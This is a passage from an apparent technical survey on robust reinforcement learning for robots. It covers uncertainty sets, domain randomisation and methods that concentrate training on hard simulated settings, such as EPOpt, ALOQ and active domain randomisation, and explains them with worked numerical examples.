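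How designers state the remaining uncertainty also matters. They commonly give each parameter its own range, but this loses the information about which combinations the data have ruled out. In a benchmark called Engagement, separate intervals for the transition probabilities gave a value between 38.4 and 49.3. When Schnitzer and colleagues converted the plausible settings into a separate range for each parameter, the bounds widened to 16.6 and 5,422.

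Their method uses the links fully when it learns from data, but only partly when it computes a policy. Solving the linked problem exactly is NP-hard in general, so they enlarge the uncertainty set until it is rectangular. The adversary may then choose a different plausible setting for each state and action. In the crate example, suppose measurements narrow friction to between 0.4 and 0.6. The enlarged problem gives pushing a value of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while the true worst case is 0.24. This estimate is still too pessimistic, but the robot now makes the right choice.

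The tightest version of the method can work by checking the corners of the region of plausible settings, but the number of corners may grow exponentially with the number of parameters. It took 2.3 seconds on the smallest betting game, which has two parameters. On the smallest rover problem, which has six parameters and about 192,000 states, it had not finished after two hours, although a slightly looser version took about two minutes.

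### Where enumeration works

All these calculations store a value for every state, which is impractical for most robots. Pinto and colleagues describe the hopper's state with 11 numbers, so a table with ten possible values for each number would need 100 billion entries. In *ADARL*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) consider it reasonable to evaluate every model when both the table of states and the uncertainty set are small. When the set is continuous, searching for the worst model at each step takes much more computation.

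An agent can still check a short list of settings if a neural network replaces the table. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, used lists of three. In one of their tasks, a cart has to balance a pole, and the three settings are three pole lengths. The agent acts only in the nominal simulator. At each learning update, it recalls an earlier state and action, and the simulator computes what the next state would have been under each of the three settings. A network Q, which estimates future return, then learns to predict

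r + γ · min{ Q(s′₁, a′₁), Q(s′₂, a′₂), Q(s′₃, a′₃) },

where s′₁ is the next state under the first setting and a′₁ is the action that the policy would take there, and likewise for the other two.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks, varying one parameter in each and testing on values that were not in the training list. The robust agent outperformed an otherwise similar non-robust agent on all nine. Because the robust agent uses three next states at every update, they also gave the non-robust agent three times as many training episodes on two of the tasks, but it still performed worse. On the same two tasks, the robust agent also outperformed an agent that trained in all three settings and averaged its errors across them.

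The results depended on which settings were on the list. For a pendulum, the original training values were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the test values ran from 1.5 to 1.7. Performance improved as Mankowitz and colleagues moved the third training value closer to the test range. For the cart and pole, with test lengths from 2.0 to 2.3 metres, raising the longest training length to 3.5 metres made the agent less robust, although it still outperformed the non-robust agent. A short list therefore works best when the designers know roughly what the agent will face.

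Mankowitz and colleagues say they chose three settings for computational efficiency, and report similar results with larger sets. Three settings can span a range of pole lengths, but three values for each of ten parameters would make 59,049 settings. Each update used 1,024 remembered transitions, so an update covering all those settings would require about 60 million simulated steps instead of 3,072. At a million steps a second, each update would take about a minute.

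The method is also pessimistic in the same way as the crate example, because its minimum can come from the longest pole in one state and the shortest in the next, even though a real pole's length doesn't change.

### A list with no end

Every approach so far requires someone to name the parameters. The list is never complete, partly because parameters have no natural level of detail. Friction can be one number for a whole floor or a separate number for each tile. With a separate number for each tile, a floor with 100 tiles has 100 parameters and, at ten values each, 10¹⁰⁰ settings. The friction of a single tile also varies with speed, temperature, dust and wear, so however detailed the list is, the designers hold something constant that varies in reality.

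Some omissions do little harm, but others, like the joint stiffness missing from the humanoid walking simulations, can make a policy collapse. The designers cannot tell which kind they have made by running more episodes in the same simulator, because every episode leaves out the same effect.

Data from the real system can help reveal that a model is incomplete. In the rover example, suppose the data put the probability of successful communication at the third position between 0.80 and 0.90 instead of between 0.55 and 0.65. No pair of channel reliabilities would then fit all three intervals. Schnitzer and colleagues treat this as evidence against the parametric model. At the confidence level they use, a correct model would produce such a contradiction at most 0.1% of the time. The contradiction would not identify what is missing, which might be a hill that blocks the signal. An incomplete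 model may also produce no contradiction, because there is too little data or because the missing effect was weak when the rover collected it.

Pinto and colleagues try to avoid listing every parameter by treating modelling errors as extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a force at the points of contact that opposes the robot's motion. One type of disturbance can therefore represent many parameters, including some that nobody thought of. But this makes the number of possibilities even larger. A force on the hopper's foot has two components, so over 1,000 steps there are 2,000 numbers to choose instead of four or ten. Pinto and colleagues therefore train an adversary to find damaging forces instead of trying every combination. The designers still have to decide where the forces act and how strong they can be, and a force on the foot may not imitate a weak hip motor well.

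## What does training on randomly sampled settings achieve?

Designers who can't train on every setting can train on a random sample of them. This is called domain randomisation, and it is now the standard way to prepare a policy trained in simulation for a physical robot. The name dates from 2017, when it mostly meant varying how simulated scenes looked, but control engineers had studied the same idea of good average performance over uncertain systems since at least the early 1990s. Random sampling covers common conditions with little computation, however many parameters there are. It does little for rare combinations of parameter values, and it depends on the ranges designers choose.

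### A new setting for each episode

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure. The designers choose which parameters to vary and set a range for each. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values uniformly from these ranges. The agent acts without seeing the values, and the learning algorithm uses the episode to update a single policy. After training, the designers run the policy on the real robot without further learning, hoping that reality will look like one more variation.

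Because this procedure maximises the mean return, it does not need every setting at every update. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ Σ p(θ)·J(π, θ) = Σ p(θ)·∇J(π, θ).

Here ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the return fastest. Averaging it over a few randomly drawn settings therefore gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the direction that improves the mean return over all settings. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a simulated pendulum of uncertain mass and length, using only one newly drawn pendulum per update. It reached about the same average cost as a controller trained with a fixed sample of 500 pendulums at every update.

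How often the simulator draws new values also matters. If friction changed at every step, its effects would partly cancel out, and the agent would never face a consistently slippery floor. Drawing once per episode solves this, but Mueller and colleagues point out that a policy can gradually infer a value that never changes and then specialise in it. In one of their examples, an investment policy was trained on assets with a fixed average return. When the average fell partway through a test, the policy was slow to reduce its investment. A policy trained on drifting averages reacted much faster and ended with a considerably better result.

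### What N draws buy

Suppose that some region of the parameter space has probability p under the sampling distribution. A single draw misses it with probability 1 − p, so N independent draws all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^N.

If N settings are drawn independently, the probability that they all miss a region of probability p is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a region with a probability of 1%, this falls below 5% at N = 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. In general, about 3/p draws are enough for a 95% chance of sampling the region at least once, regardless of the number of parameters. By comparison, a grid with ten values for each of ten parameters has 10 billion settings.

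The same calculation can be used to test a finished policy. If the policy succeeds in 299 newly drawn settings, the designers can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 1% of settings, weighted by their probability. This assumes that the policy either always succeeds or always fails in a given setting. The draws must be new because training may have fitted the policy to the old ones. Testing many policies on the same draws also weakens the test, since one may pass by luck. To keep 95% confidence in whichever of a million candidates passes, the designers need (1 − p)^N to be below 0.05 divided by a million, where p is 0.01 and N is the number of draws. This takes only 1,673 draws because N grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

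An agent can sample a region during training without learning to handle it. Each single-mass hopper trained for 36,000 episodes. In that time, a region with a probability of 1% comes up about 360 times, or two or three times in each round of 240 episodes, while a region with a probability of one in 10,000 comes up only three or four times in all of training. An agent is unlikely to learn a new gait from so few episodes. Training on the mean return also gives it little incentive to do so, because even a complete failure in that region lowers the mean by only a ten-thousandth of the return lost.

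### Ten bad values at once

Random sampling does not reliably cover rare combinations of settings. Suppose a robot has ten parameters, each drawn independently, and call the worst tenth of each range bad. All ten are bad with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in 10 billion draws. Designers would need about 30 billion episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing this once. This region is the same size as one cell of the grid with ten values per parameter, so random sampling has no advantage over the grid for reaching that particular cell.

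A randomly sampled setting typically has one bad parameter value. About one in 600 has five or more, and about one in 110,000 has seven or more. Over 36,000 episodes, the agent would therefore train on about 60 settings with at least five bad values, and probably none with seven or more.

Ignoring such combinations may be sensible if these probabilities are right, but the figure of one in 10 billion comes from assuming independence, not from measurement.

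### Parameters that vary together

Cold weather can lower a robot's battery voltage, thicken the grease in its joints and harden the rubber on its feet. If cold days make up 1% of the robot's working life and push all ten parameters into their worst tenth, the combination has a probability of at least 1%. Independent sampling would understate that probability by a factor of 100 million. Drawing a temperature first and then calculating the ten parameters from it would include the combination in about one of every 100 training episodes.

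Sampling parameters independently can also fill training with robots that the data rule out. The recorded motion of the earlier point mass determined only a − 2c, where a is the strength of its response to commands and c is its damping. Suppose the data put a − 2c within 0.02 of 0.8, and the designers draw a from 0.8 to 1.2 and c from 0 to 0.2, independently. About 90% of the pairs then contradict the data. At the extremes, the simulated robot responds to the recorded commands 0.5 or 1.5 times as strongly as the real one. A policy that allows for these robots gives up performance without any benefit.

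Few designers appear to specify how the parameters vary together. The methods described below adjust the ranges automatically but still draw each parameter independently. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates all the parameters from experiments and samples uniformly from the resulting confidence ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is centred on the best estimate and stretched in the directions that the data constrain least. It can therefore include pairs in which a and c are both high and exclude pairs in which only one is.

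The choice of shape matters more as parameters are added. In ten dimensions, an ellipsoid fills at most 0.25% of the smallest box of separate ranges that contains it, so nearly all independent draws from the box fall outside the ellipsoid. However, the ellipsoid requires data from the real system. Without such data, designers can at least model the shared causes they know about, such as temperature or payload.

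### How wide should the ranges be?

A one-dimensional system shows what a range that is too narrow or too wide can cost. Its position x changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ + noise,

where a is the unknown parameter and the goal is to keep x near zero. Suppose the policy has no memory and sets uₜ = k·xₜ for some fixed k. Each step then multiplies x by a + k before the noise is added. If a + k lies between −1 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 1, the long-run variance of x is 1/(1 − (a + k)²). Otherwise the deviations never settle. When a is uniform over a range and control effort costs nothing, the k with the lowest average variance is minus the midpoint of the range.

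| Training range for a | Best k | Variance if a is really 1.1 | Variance if a is really 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 | −1.1 | 1.00 | Grows without limit |
| 1.0 to 2.6 | −1.8 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.0 to 2.6 | None | – | – |

The narrow range works best if it is right, but fails badly if a is really 2.2. The wider range protects against this, but nearly doubles the variance if a is actually 1.1. No fixed k stabilises every system in a range wider than 2. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example with just two possible systems, a = 1.1 and a = −1.1. No fixed k stabilises both, but a rule that also uses the previous position does. Wide randomisation can therefore fail because of the kind of policy used, as well as the ranges chosen.

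Uniform sampling can also fail within a range that one policy can handle. Mehta and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft whose main engine strength varied from 8 to 20. Weaker engines make landing harder, and below 7.5 it becomes impossible. An agent trained on strengths sampled uniformly from the full range made no significant progress on those from 8 to 11, even though they supplied a quarter of its episodes. An agent that trained more on difficult settings did much better there, so these strengths were learnable, but uniform sampling had not provided enough useful practice on them.

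One reason, suggested in *Quantification before Selection* (Xu, Ma and Li, 2022), is that very hard settings give an agent that has just started training no useful learning signal. If every action ends in a crash, the agent can't learn which actions were better. Mehta and colleagues also cite evidence that the training required grows exponentially with the number of randomised parameters. This is consistent with the 299 draws, which ensure only that a region comes up, not that a policy can learn to handle everything that comes up.

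According to Mehta and colleagues, designers adjust the sampling ranges by trial and error after a policy fails on the real system. They often end up with arbitrary ranges and little idea of how each one affected the policy. Repeated tests on the robot also mean that the final test is no longer independent, because the designers have fitted the ranges to that particular machine.

### Ranges that widen automatically

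OpenAI's attempt to automate the choice came in 2019, with a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes training that begins with a single simulated environment, calibrated to the physical hand. Each parameter's range therefore starts as a single point. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. It picks one parameter at random and sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range.
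2. It draws the other parameters from their current ranges, runs the policy and records how many goals the hand reaches before dropping the cube or running out of time.
3. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves that end outwards by a fixed amount. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the end back inwards.

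Ordinary training on random draws continues alongside these tests, so the policy learns an easy version of the task first and meets more variation only as it improves. OpenAI reported that the physical hand succeeded in 60% of attempts at scrambles that take 15 face rotations to undo, and in 20% of attempts at the hardest, which take 26. If the rotations were independent, 20% over 26 rotations would mean a success rate of about 94% per rotation. This implies that the hand was fairly reliable, though its overall success rates were still well short of what a useful machine would need.

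Each test sets only one parameter to an extreme. With ten parameters, even when one is at its worst value, the other nine all fall in their worst tenths only once in a billion tests. The policy can therefore pass the test for every range and still fail when several parameters are extreme at once.

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, object that testing the ends skews the training data towards them. In OpenAI's implementation, half of the training time went on such episodes. Their own method, DORAEMON, changes the whole distribution at once. It looks for the distribution ν with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, for which the policy still succeeds often enough:

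maximise H(ν), subject to P(success) ≥ α.

The designers choose the required success rate α and define what counts as success. Between policy updates, the algorithm considers slightly different distributions and estimates the success rate under each by reweighting episodes it already has. Suppose 80 of the last 100 episodes had easy settings, with 76 successes, and 20 had hard ones, with 14 successes. To estimate the success rate under a distribution with 60% easy and 40% hard settings, the algorithm gives each easy episode a weight of 0.75 and each hard one a weight of 2. The estimate is (0.75 × 76 + 2 × 14)/100 = 85%, so the algorithm may widen the distribution if α is 0.8 but not if α is 0.9. Because these estimates can be too optimistic, the algorithm also includes a step for moving back to a nearby, easier distribution.

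In simulation, Tiboni and colleagues found that DORAEMON solved standard tasks over a much wider range of dynamics than other randomisation methods, and it needed no episodes beyond those used for training. However, α limits only the average rate of failure, so the failures can all be in one region. In one of their examples, a cart must hold its position on a slope of unknown angle. If its greatest force is half its weight, it can't hold on any slope steeper than 30 degrees. With α = 0.8, a uniform range could still widen to 37.5 degrees in each direction, and a fifth of the training would be on impossible slopes.

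Both methods test what the policy can handle in simulation, but neither uses data from the real robot to decide when to stop widening the ranges. The widening may therefore end before the ranges include the real robot's setting, or continue long after they do. Designers don't have to set each range by hand, but they still need some other reason to think that the real setting lies inside the ranges.

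### When does randomisation close the gap?

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) give the clearest general analysis in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They study how large a policy's regret can be in the real environment after training in a simulator with M equally likely settings, one of which exactly matches the real environment. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest possible mean return, and that this policy can remember the episode so far.

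Suppose some policy has a regret of at most C in each of the M settings. Its total regret is then at most M·C. Since the settings are equally likely, the policy with the highest mean return has the smallest total regret, so its total is also at most M·C. Regret is never negative, so this policy's regret in any one setting, including the real one, is at most M·C.

It remains to find a policy with a small C. If the settings differ clearly, the agent can perform a few informative actions, work out which setting it is in and then act optimally. Chen and colleagues show that the randomised policy's regret then grows only with a power of the logarithm of H, the number of steps in the episode. If the settings may be hard to tell apart, the bound is proportional to

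D·√(M³·H·log(MH)),

where D limits the average time needed to get from any state to any other. For fixed M and D, an episode 100 times as long raises the bound by a factor of little more than 10, so the loss per step shrinks. In the hardest cases no policy can avoid a regret that grows with √H.

The assumption about D is restrictive because it requires that the agent can recover from any mistake. A robot that breaks when it falls does not satisfy it, and neither does the simulated hopper, whose episode ends when it falls. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption, regret can grow in proportion to H, in which case randomisation may achieve almost nothing.

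For continuous parameters, M·C becomes C/ν plus an allowance for small differences between settings, where ν is the probability of drawing a setting close to the real one. The allowance is small only if the policy's return changes smoothly near the real setting. If "close" means within a particular tenth of the range for each of ten independent parameters, ν is one in 10 billion, and the bound is too weak to be useful. A policy may do far better than its bound, and often will if only a few of the parameters matter. But the theory gives no reason to expect good transfer just because a very wide distribution contains the real setting.

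### Sharper results for linear systems

Linear systems allow more precise answers. Fujinami and colleagues' work on sampling from an ellipsoid of possible systems compares three ways of designing a controller from N experiments on an unknown system. The first uses the best estimate of the system, the second minimises the largest regret over the ellipsoid, and the third, domain randomisation, minimises the average cost over it. The costs are quadratic, so large deviations count disproportionately, and the controllers have no memory.

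With enough data, the excess cost of all three controllers falls at least as fast as 1/N. Randomisation and trusting the estimate both match the best possible rate up to a constant factor. The bound for the minimax-regret controller can be several times larger. For example, it is ten times as large, ignoring constants, if the data determine ten parameters equally precisely but only one affects the cost. Fujinami and colleagues do not have a matching lower bound, so it is unclear whether this controller actually performs worse.

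With little data, designing a controller as if the estimate were exact can be dangerous. In one example, the true value of a is 1.05 and the estimate is 1.01. The controller designed for 1.01 uses k = −0.0424, which leaves a growth factor of 1.0076 per step, so a deviation doubles in about 90 steps. In simulations of a system with three state variables, both randomisation and the minimax-regret controller stabilised the system after fewer experiments than the controller designed for the estimate. Only the minimax-regret controller has a proof supporting this advantage. The proven data requirement for randomisation is higher than for the controller designed for the estimate.

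Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the best average policy. The pendulum paper proves this for gradient-based training on a fixed sample of linear systems, provided that the systems are sufficiently alike. Even in the most favourable case, the condition allows the matrices that describe any two systems to differ by only about two millionths. In the paper's simulations, one coefficient varied by about 0.05, and training still converged. Fujinami and colleagues found that large differences caused failures only when no single controller could stabilise all the systems. The condition is probably much stricter than necessary, so the theorem does not explain why randomisation works in practice.

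Two papers from 2026 extend these results. Fujinami and colleagues prove convergence for controllers with a short memory, again for systems that are similar enough. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) develops an algorithm that keeps the controller stable as it improves, and argues that randomisation still lacks the rigorous guarantees that control engineers expect.

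All the linear results assume that the real system belongs to the family of models. Fujinami and colleagues leave the case of a real system outside that family to future work, even though they consider robustness to wrong models a key explanation for the success of randomisation in robotics.

### Tests on physical machines

The hardware tests in these papers are encouraging but small. In 2025, Fujinami and colleagues tested controllers on a motor-driven inverted pendulum for which they had only coarse estimates of several physical parameters. A controller designed for a distribution around those estimates kept the pendulum upright and near the centre more often than one designed as if the estimates were exact. The comparison is fair, but the machine is simple and the controllers are linear.

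Tiboni and colleagues tested a harder task, in which an arm with seven joints pushed a box of unknown weight, centre of mass and contact properties. The policy, trained only in simulation, succeeded without further learning. Mehta and colleagues used a small four-jointed arm that had to reach a target, and randomised the maximum torque and control gain of every joint. Uniform randomisation transferred less reliably to the real arm than their method of seeking out difficult settings. Both methods sampled from the same ranges, so the ranges alone cannot explain the difference.

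## Can training be concentrated on the hard settings?

Under uniform sampling, the agent trains on settings it has already mastered as often as on any others. Several methods, published between 2016 and 2022, shift training towards the settings where the policy does badly or where its behaviour matters most. In simulation, they have often produced more robust policies than random sampling, and performance on easy settings has dropped only slightly when only a few parameters varied. With more parameters, the results are less consistent, partly because the hard settings are more difficult to find.

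### Keeping the worst episodes

EPOpt, the algorithm behind the hopper results in earlier sections, does not search for hard settings at all. It samples many settings at random and learns only from the episodes that went worst. In their main comparison, Rajeswaran and colleagues repeated these steps 200 times:

1. Draw 240 parameter settings from the designers' distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode of up to 1,000 steps in each setting, and record the return.
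3. Find the return that separates the worst fraction ε of the episodes from the others.
4. Keep the episodes at or below that return and discard the rest.
5. Update the policy using only the episodes kept.

With ε = 0.1, each update uses 24 episodes and approximately maximises the CVaR for the worst 10% of cases. With ε = 1, the algorithm keeps every episode and reduces to ordinary domain randomisation.

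The first 100 rounds always used ε = 1, because learning was unstable when a small ε applied from the start. The update makes actions from better episodes more likely and actions from worse episodes less likely. An agent early in training that trains only on its failures learns mostly what to avoid, because it sees few successful hops.

The algorithm also compares each return with a baseline, a prediction of the return fitted only to the episodes kept. A hopper that falls after 400 steps can then count as a success if the other hoppers in the worst tenth usually fall after 300. Without the baseline, performance dropped quickly once ε changed to 0.1.

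### Results for different fractions

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the hopper policies on a grid of settings that covered its four varied parameters.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess model only | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 | 3,272 |
| ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 | 3,604 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 | 3,567 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,362 | 3,483 |
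| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 | 3,396 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 | 3,083 |

A return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. By that measure, the policy trained on the best guess fell in more than half of the tests. The policy trained on all the random settings fell in somewhat more than a quarter, and the one trained on the worst tenth fell in between 5% and 10%. Varying the settings accounted for all of the improvement in the mean, while concentrating on the bad episodes removed most of the remaining falls.

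The 10th percentile did not improve steadily as ε fell. It rose to 1,516 at ε = 0.75, then dropped at ε = 0.5 to below its value at ε = 1. Differences of a few hundred points may therefore be chance variation between training runs, but the rise from 1,354 to 2,848 is much larger. All four measures were lower at ε = 0.05 than at ε = 0.1, so a smaller fraction does not always make a policy more robust.

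### Discarded episodes and bad luck

With ε = 0.1, the simulator runs 24,000 episodes in the last 100 rounds, and the policy learns from 2,400 of them. Halving ε halves the number it learns from. To keep 24 episodes per update at ε = 0.01, designers would have to run 2,400 episodes in every round.

This overhead does not depend on the number of parameters, but EPOpt can only train on hard settings that it draws at random, and it seldom draws any from a very rare region.

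Running one episode per setting also makes it difficult to distinguish hard settings from bad luck. Rajeswaran and colleagues' objective ranks settings by expected return, but the algorithm ranks single episodes, which can go badly because of an unlucky starting position or an unhelpful exploratory action. Suppose 10% of settings are hard, and the hopper falls in 50% of episodes in those settings and 10% of episodes in the others. Then 240 episodes will include about 12 falls in hard settings and 22 in easy ones. If the worst 24 episodes are a random selection of these falls, only about nine come from hard settings.

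*Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2021) averages several episodes in each setting before ranking the settings. In the example, running five episodes in each of the 240 settings would raise the number of hard settings among the worst 24 from about nine to about 15, but would take five times as many episodes. The extra episodes would be less useful for the finished hopper policy. At ε = 0.1, its 10th-percentile return within each setting was almost the same as its mean, so luck had little effect by the end of training.

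### Predicting which settings are hard

EPOpt runs all 240 episodes to find the worst 24. In *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search*, Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran (2019) point out that the return usually depends systematically on the parameters, which EPOpt ignores. If the hopper struggles at torso masses of 8.5 and 9, it will probably struggle at 8.8 too.

They model this dependence with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it has to estimate. The options are parameter settings and the payoff is the negative of the agent's return, so the algorithm searches for settings where the agent fails. It models the return as a fourth-degree polynomial in the parameters. For each test, it randomly draws a polynomial that is plausible given the results so far, then tries the setting with the lowest predicted return. This randomness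 leads it to explore settings where the return is still uncertain.

In one version, each round starts with 30 such tests. The algorithm then draws 300 settings from the designers' distribution, predicts the return in each without running the simulator, and runs only the 30 with the lowest predicted returns. The policy learns from those 30 episodes. The round takes 60 episodes, 75% fewer than EPOpt's 240.

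When only torso mass varied, the resulting hopper and half-cheetah (a simulated two-legged runner) did about as well as Rajeswaran and colleagues had reported for EPOpt, or better. Reducing the total to 30 episodes per round still worked for the half-cheetah but left the hopper unstable in one range of masses. The 75% savings held when ground friction varied too, although Narayanaswami and colleagues show only one training run for each of those results.

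The predictions were good on average but sometimes badly wrong. With a perfect model, the easiest setting selected would be at about the 10th percentile of returns. With 30 tests and 30 training episodes, its median percentile was 11.6, but in one round it was 47.8. With 30 tests and 15 training episodes, it once reached 98, so one of the easiest settings had been selected as hard.

The larger obstacle is the number of parameters. A fourth-degree polynomial has 5 coefficients for one parameter, 15 for two, 70 for four and 1,001 for ten. The bandit fits a new polynomial each round because the policy has changed, so with ten parameters it would probably need far more tests than the 240 episodes it is meant to replace. A quadratic in ten parameters has only 66 coefficients, but it cannot represent a narrow region of failure, such as the resonance at a medium load described earlier.

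### Rare events with large effects

Designers who care only about the mean return may also need to concentrate training. Suppose a collision occurs in 0.1% of episodes and subtracts 50,000 points, which lowers the mean return by 50. A batch of 240 random episodes contains no collision 79% of the time, so nothing in it trains the agent to avoid one. A batch with a single collision puts the average loss at about 208 points instead of 50. Learning from such batches is slow and erratic.

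Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2018), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, call these significant rare events. Their method, ALOQ, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function's value at untested points and states how uncertain each prediction is. The function here is the return, and its inputs are both the policy and the parameter setting. At each step, ALOQ does the following:

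1. For each candidate policy, it averages the predicted returns over the designers' distribution of settings.
2. It picks a policy whose average is high or still very uncertain.
3. It picks the setting whose result would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average.
4. It runs the simulator and updates the model.
5. It runs the best policy found so far in another informative setting, to check that its estimated average is not a fluke.

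ALOQ uses the designers' probabilities only when averaging, so it can simulate collisions often without overestimating how common they are. EPOpt, by contrast, is designed to give bad outcomes extra weight.

In one test, a simulated arm had to reach a target near a wall whose position was uncertain. If the arm aimed straight for the target, it had a 12% chance of hitting the wall. Over 20 runs, the median expected cost was 8.9 with ALOQ, 16.4 when the same method chose its settings at random, and 28.3 with trust region policy optimisation, the algorithm that trained the hoppers. In a second test, some angles of one joint carried a 5% risk of breaking it. The median costs, in the same order, were 7.7, 15.4 and 148.0. Running trust region policy optimisation for 10,000 episodes did not help, because it had already settled on a policy that ignored the risk.

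These events are not very rare. Damage was also common in a test with a six-legged robot, where each of four legs had a 10% chance of being shortened and a 5% chance of being missing, so all four were intact only 52% of the time. The experiments show that ALOQ can handle harmful events that occur in a few per cent of episodes, but they don't show that it would find an unsuspected event with a probability of one in 10,000.

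ALOQ saves simulator runs but needs heavy calculation between them. This calculation grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs means about eight times as much calculation at each step. The model must also cover every policy parameter and every environment parameter. The arm's policy had three parameters. The walking controller had 36, which the team reduced to six by searching only a ready-made collection of gaits. ALOQ is impractical for a neural network with thousands of weights.

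### Choosing the distribution for the next update

*Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2019) removes the restriction to small policies. An ordinary learning algorithm updates the neural network, and a Gaussian process is used only to choose the distribution of settings for the next batch. Its predictions of how good the policy will be after the update guide the choice towards settings from which the agent should learn most, whether or not they are the hardest.

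The prediction has to depend on the current policy, because a policy benefits from different practice early and late in training. The model receives a "fingerprint" of the policy instead of the network's weights, which numbered more than 20,000 for the half-cheetah. The fingerprint consists of the number of updates so far and the average and spread of either the states the policy visits or the actions it takes. Very different policies could share a fingerprint, but it only has to contain enough information to choose the next batch. Both kinds of fingerprint worked about equally well.

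After each update, the method estimates the new policy's mean return under the designers' original distribution and adds the result to its data. Training on an unrepresentative batch biases the update, and these estimates let the method learn to avoid distributions whose bias does more harm than good.

Paul and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent earns more by walking closer to a cliff whose position varies, but loses 5,000 points if it falls. In the second, the half-cheetah's target speed is 2, except in 2% of episodes, when it is 4 and carries a large bonus. In the third, a four-legged robot called the ant has a 5% chance of damage, which carries a large penalty, whenever it exceeds a speed of 2. The table gives the median expected return over ten training runs.

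| Settings used in training | Cliff | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | −136 | 1,071 | −1,669 |
| EPOpt | 282 | 4,066 | −1,607 |
| A randomly chosen distribution for each update | 359 | 2,133 | 576 |
| Fingerprint policy optimisation | 442 | 5,464 | 674 |

Hard settings are not always the important ones. In the half-cheetah task, the rare event is a bonus, so an algorithm that learns from the worst episodes would discard the episodes that contain it. For this task, Paul and colleagues made EPOpt keep the best episodes instead. It then did fairly well but needed about five times as many samples as their own method.

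On the ant task, choosing a damage probability at random for each update eventually worked nearly as well as choosing it with the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process had converged to about 50%, which is also the average of the random choices. Fixing the probability anywhere from 30% to 70% gave similar final results, though learning was slower at first. Most of the final benefit on this task therefore came from making damage about ten times as common. If designers know which event to worry about, they may get much of the benefit by simulating it more often.

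The method scales well with the size of the policy but not with the number of environment parameters. Estimating the mean return after every update requires a sum or numerical integral over all the settings, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as it does for a grid. Each of the three tasks varied only one quantity.

### Looking for unusual behaviour

In Active Domain Randomisation, Mehta and colleagues train a second learner, the sampler, to propose settings, which avoids both the polynomial and the integral. The agent learns from an episode in each proposed setting and also runs, without learning, in a default setting. A classifier network then predicts from the agent's behaviour whether each episode came from the default or a proposed setting. The sampler earns a reward when the classifier correctly identifies an episode as coming from a proposed setting.

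An agent that can cope with a change should behave much as it does in the default setting, so the sampler should choose settings less often once the agent has mastered them. This happened in the spacecraft task. For the first 650,000 steps the sampler covered all engine strengths about equally. It then chose strong engines more often until the agent could land with them, and after that it moved to weak ones. The sampler is a group of learners, and the algorithm pushes them to differ, which reduces the risk that they all propose the same setting.

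Unusual behaviour is an imperfect sign of difficulty. A good driver brakes earlier on ice than on a dry road, so a classifier could still tell icy drives from dry ones even after the driver had mastered both. The signal also doesn't separate hard settings from those where success is almost impossible. When Mehta and colleagues let the engine strength go as low as 6, the sampler concentrated on values below about 8, where landing was almost impossible, and the agent's policy degenerated. They corrected this by narrowing the range.

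The method doubles the amount of simulation because it runs a default episode for every training episode, and it also has to train the sampler and the classifier. It may make each training episode more useful. It needs no table or grid that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and it outperformed uniform sampling on a simulated arm with eight varied parameters, two for each joint. Among these methods, this is the best evidence that training can be concentrated on hard settings when several parameters vary. However, the evidence comes from one kind of arm, and the sampler is not guaranteed to find a small region of failure among eight parameters.

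*Quantification before Selection* instead looks for settings where the agent's predictions of its own future return are most wrong. Xu and colleagues reason that these settings lie at the edge of the agent's ability. They combine the prediction error with a preference for settings the agent has rarely visited. The error comes from calculations the learning algorithm already makes, so the method needs no classifier or default episodes. But it divides the parameter space into bins and must store a score for each one. Eight bins for each of seven parameters would make about two million combinations, so most scores would be based on no data.

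### Does practice on hard settings harm easy ones?

For the hopper, lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduced the median return by 5% and the 90th percentile by 6%. At ε = 0.05 the losses were about 15%. In a variant of the arm task with uncertain joint friction, ALOQ reduced the share of very high-cost outcomes to 0.2%, from 4.2% for a policy designed for the single most likely friction. The share of very low-cost outcomes also fell, from 67% to 61%, but most designers would accept this trade-off and the hopper's.

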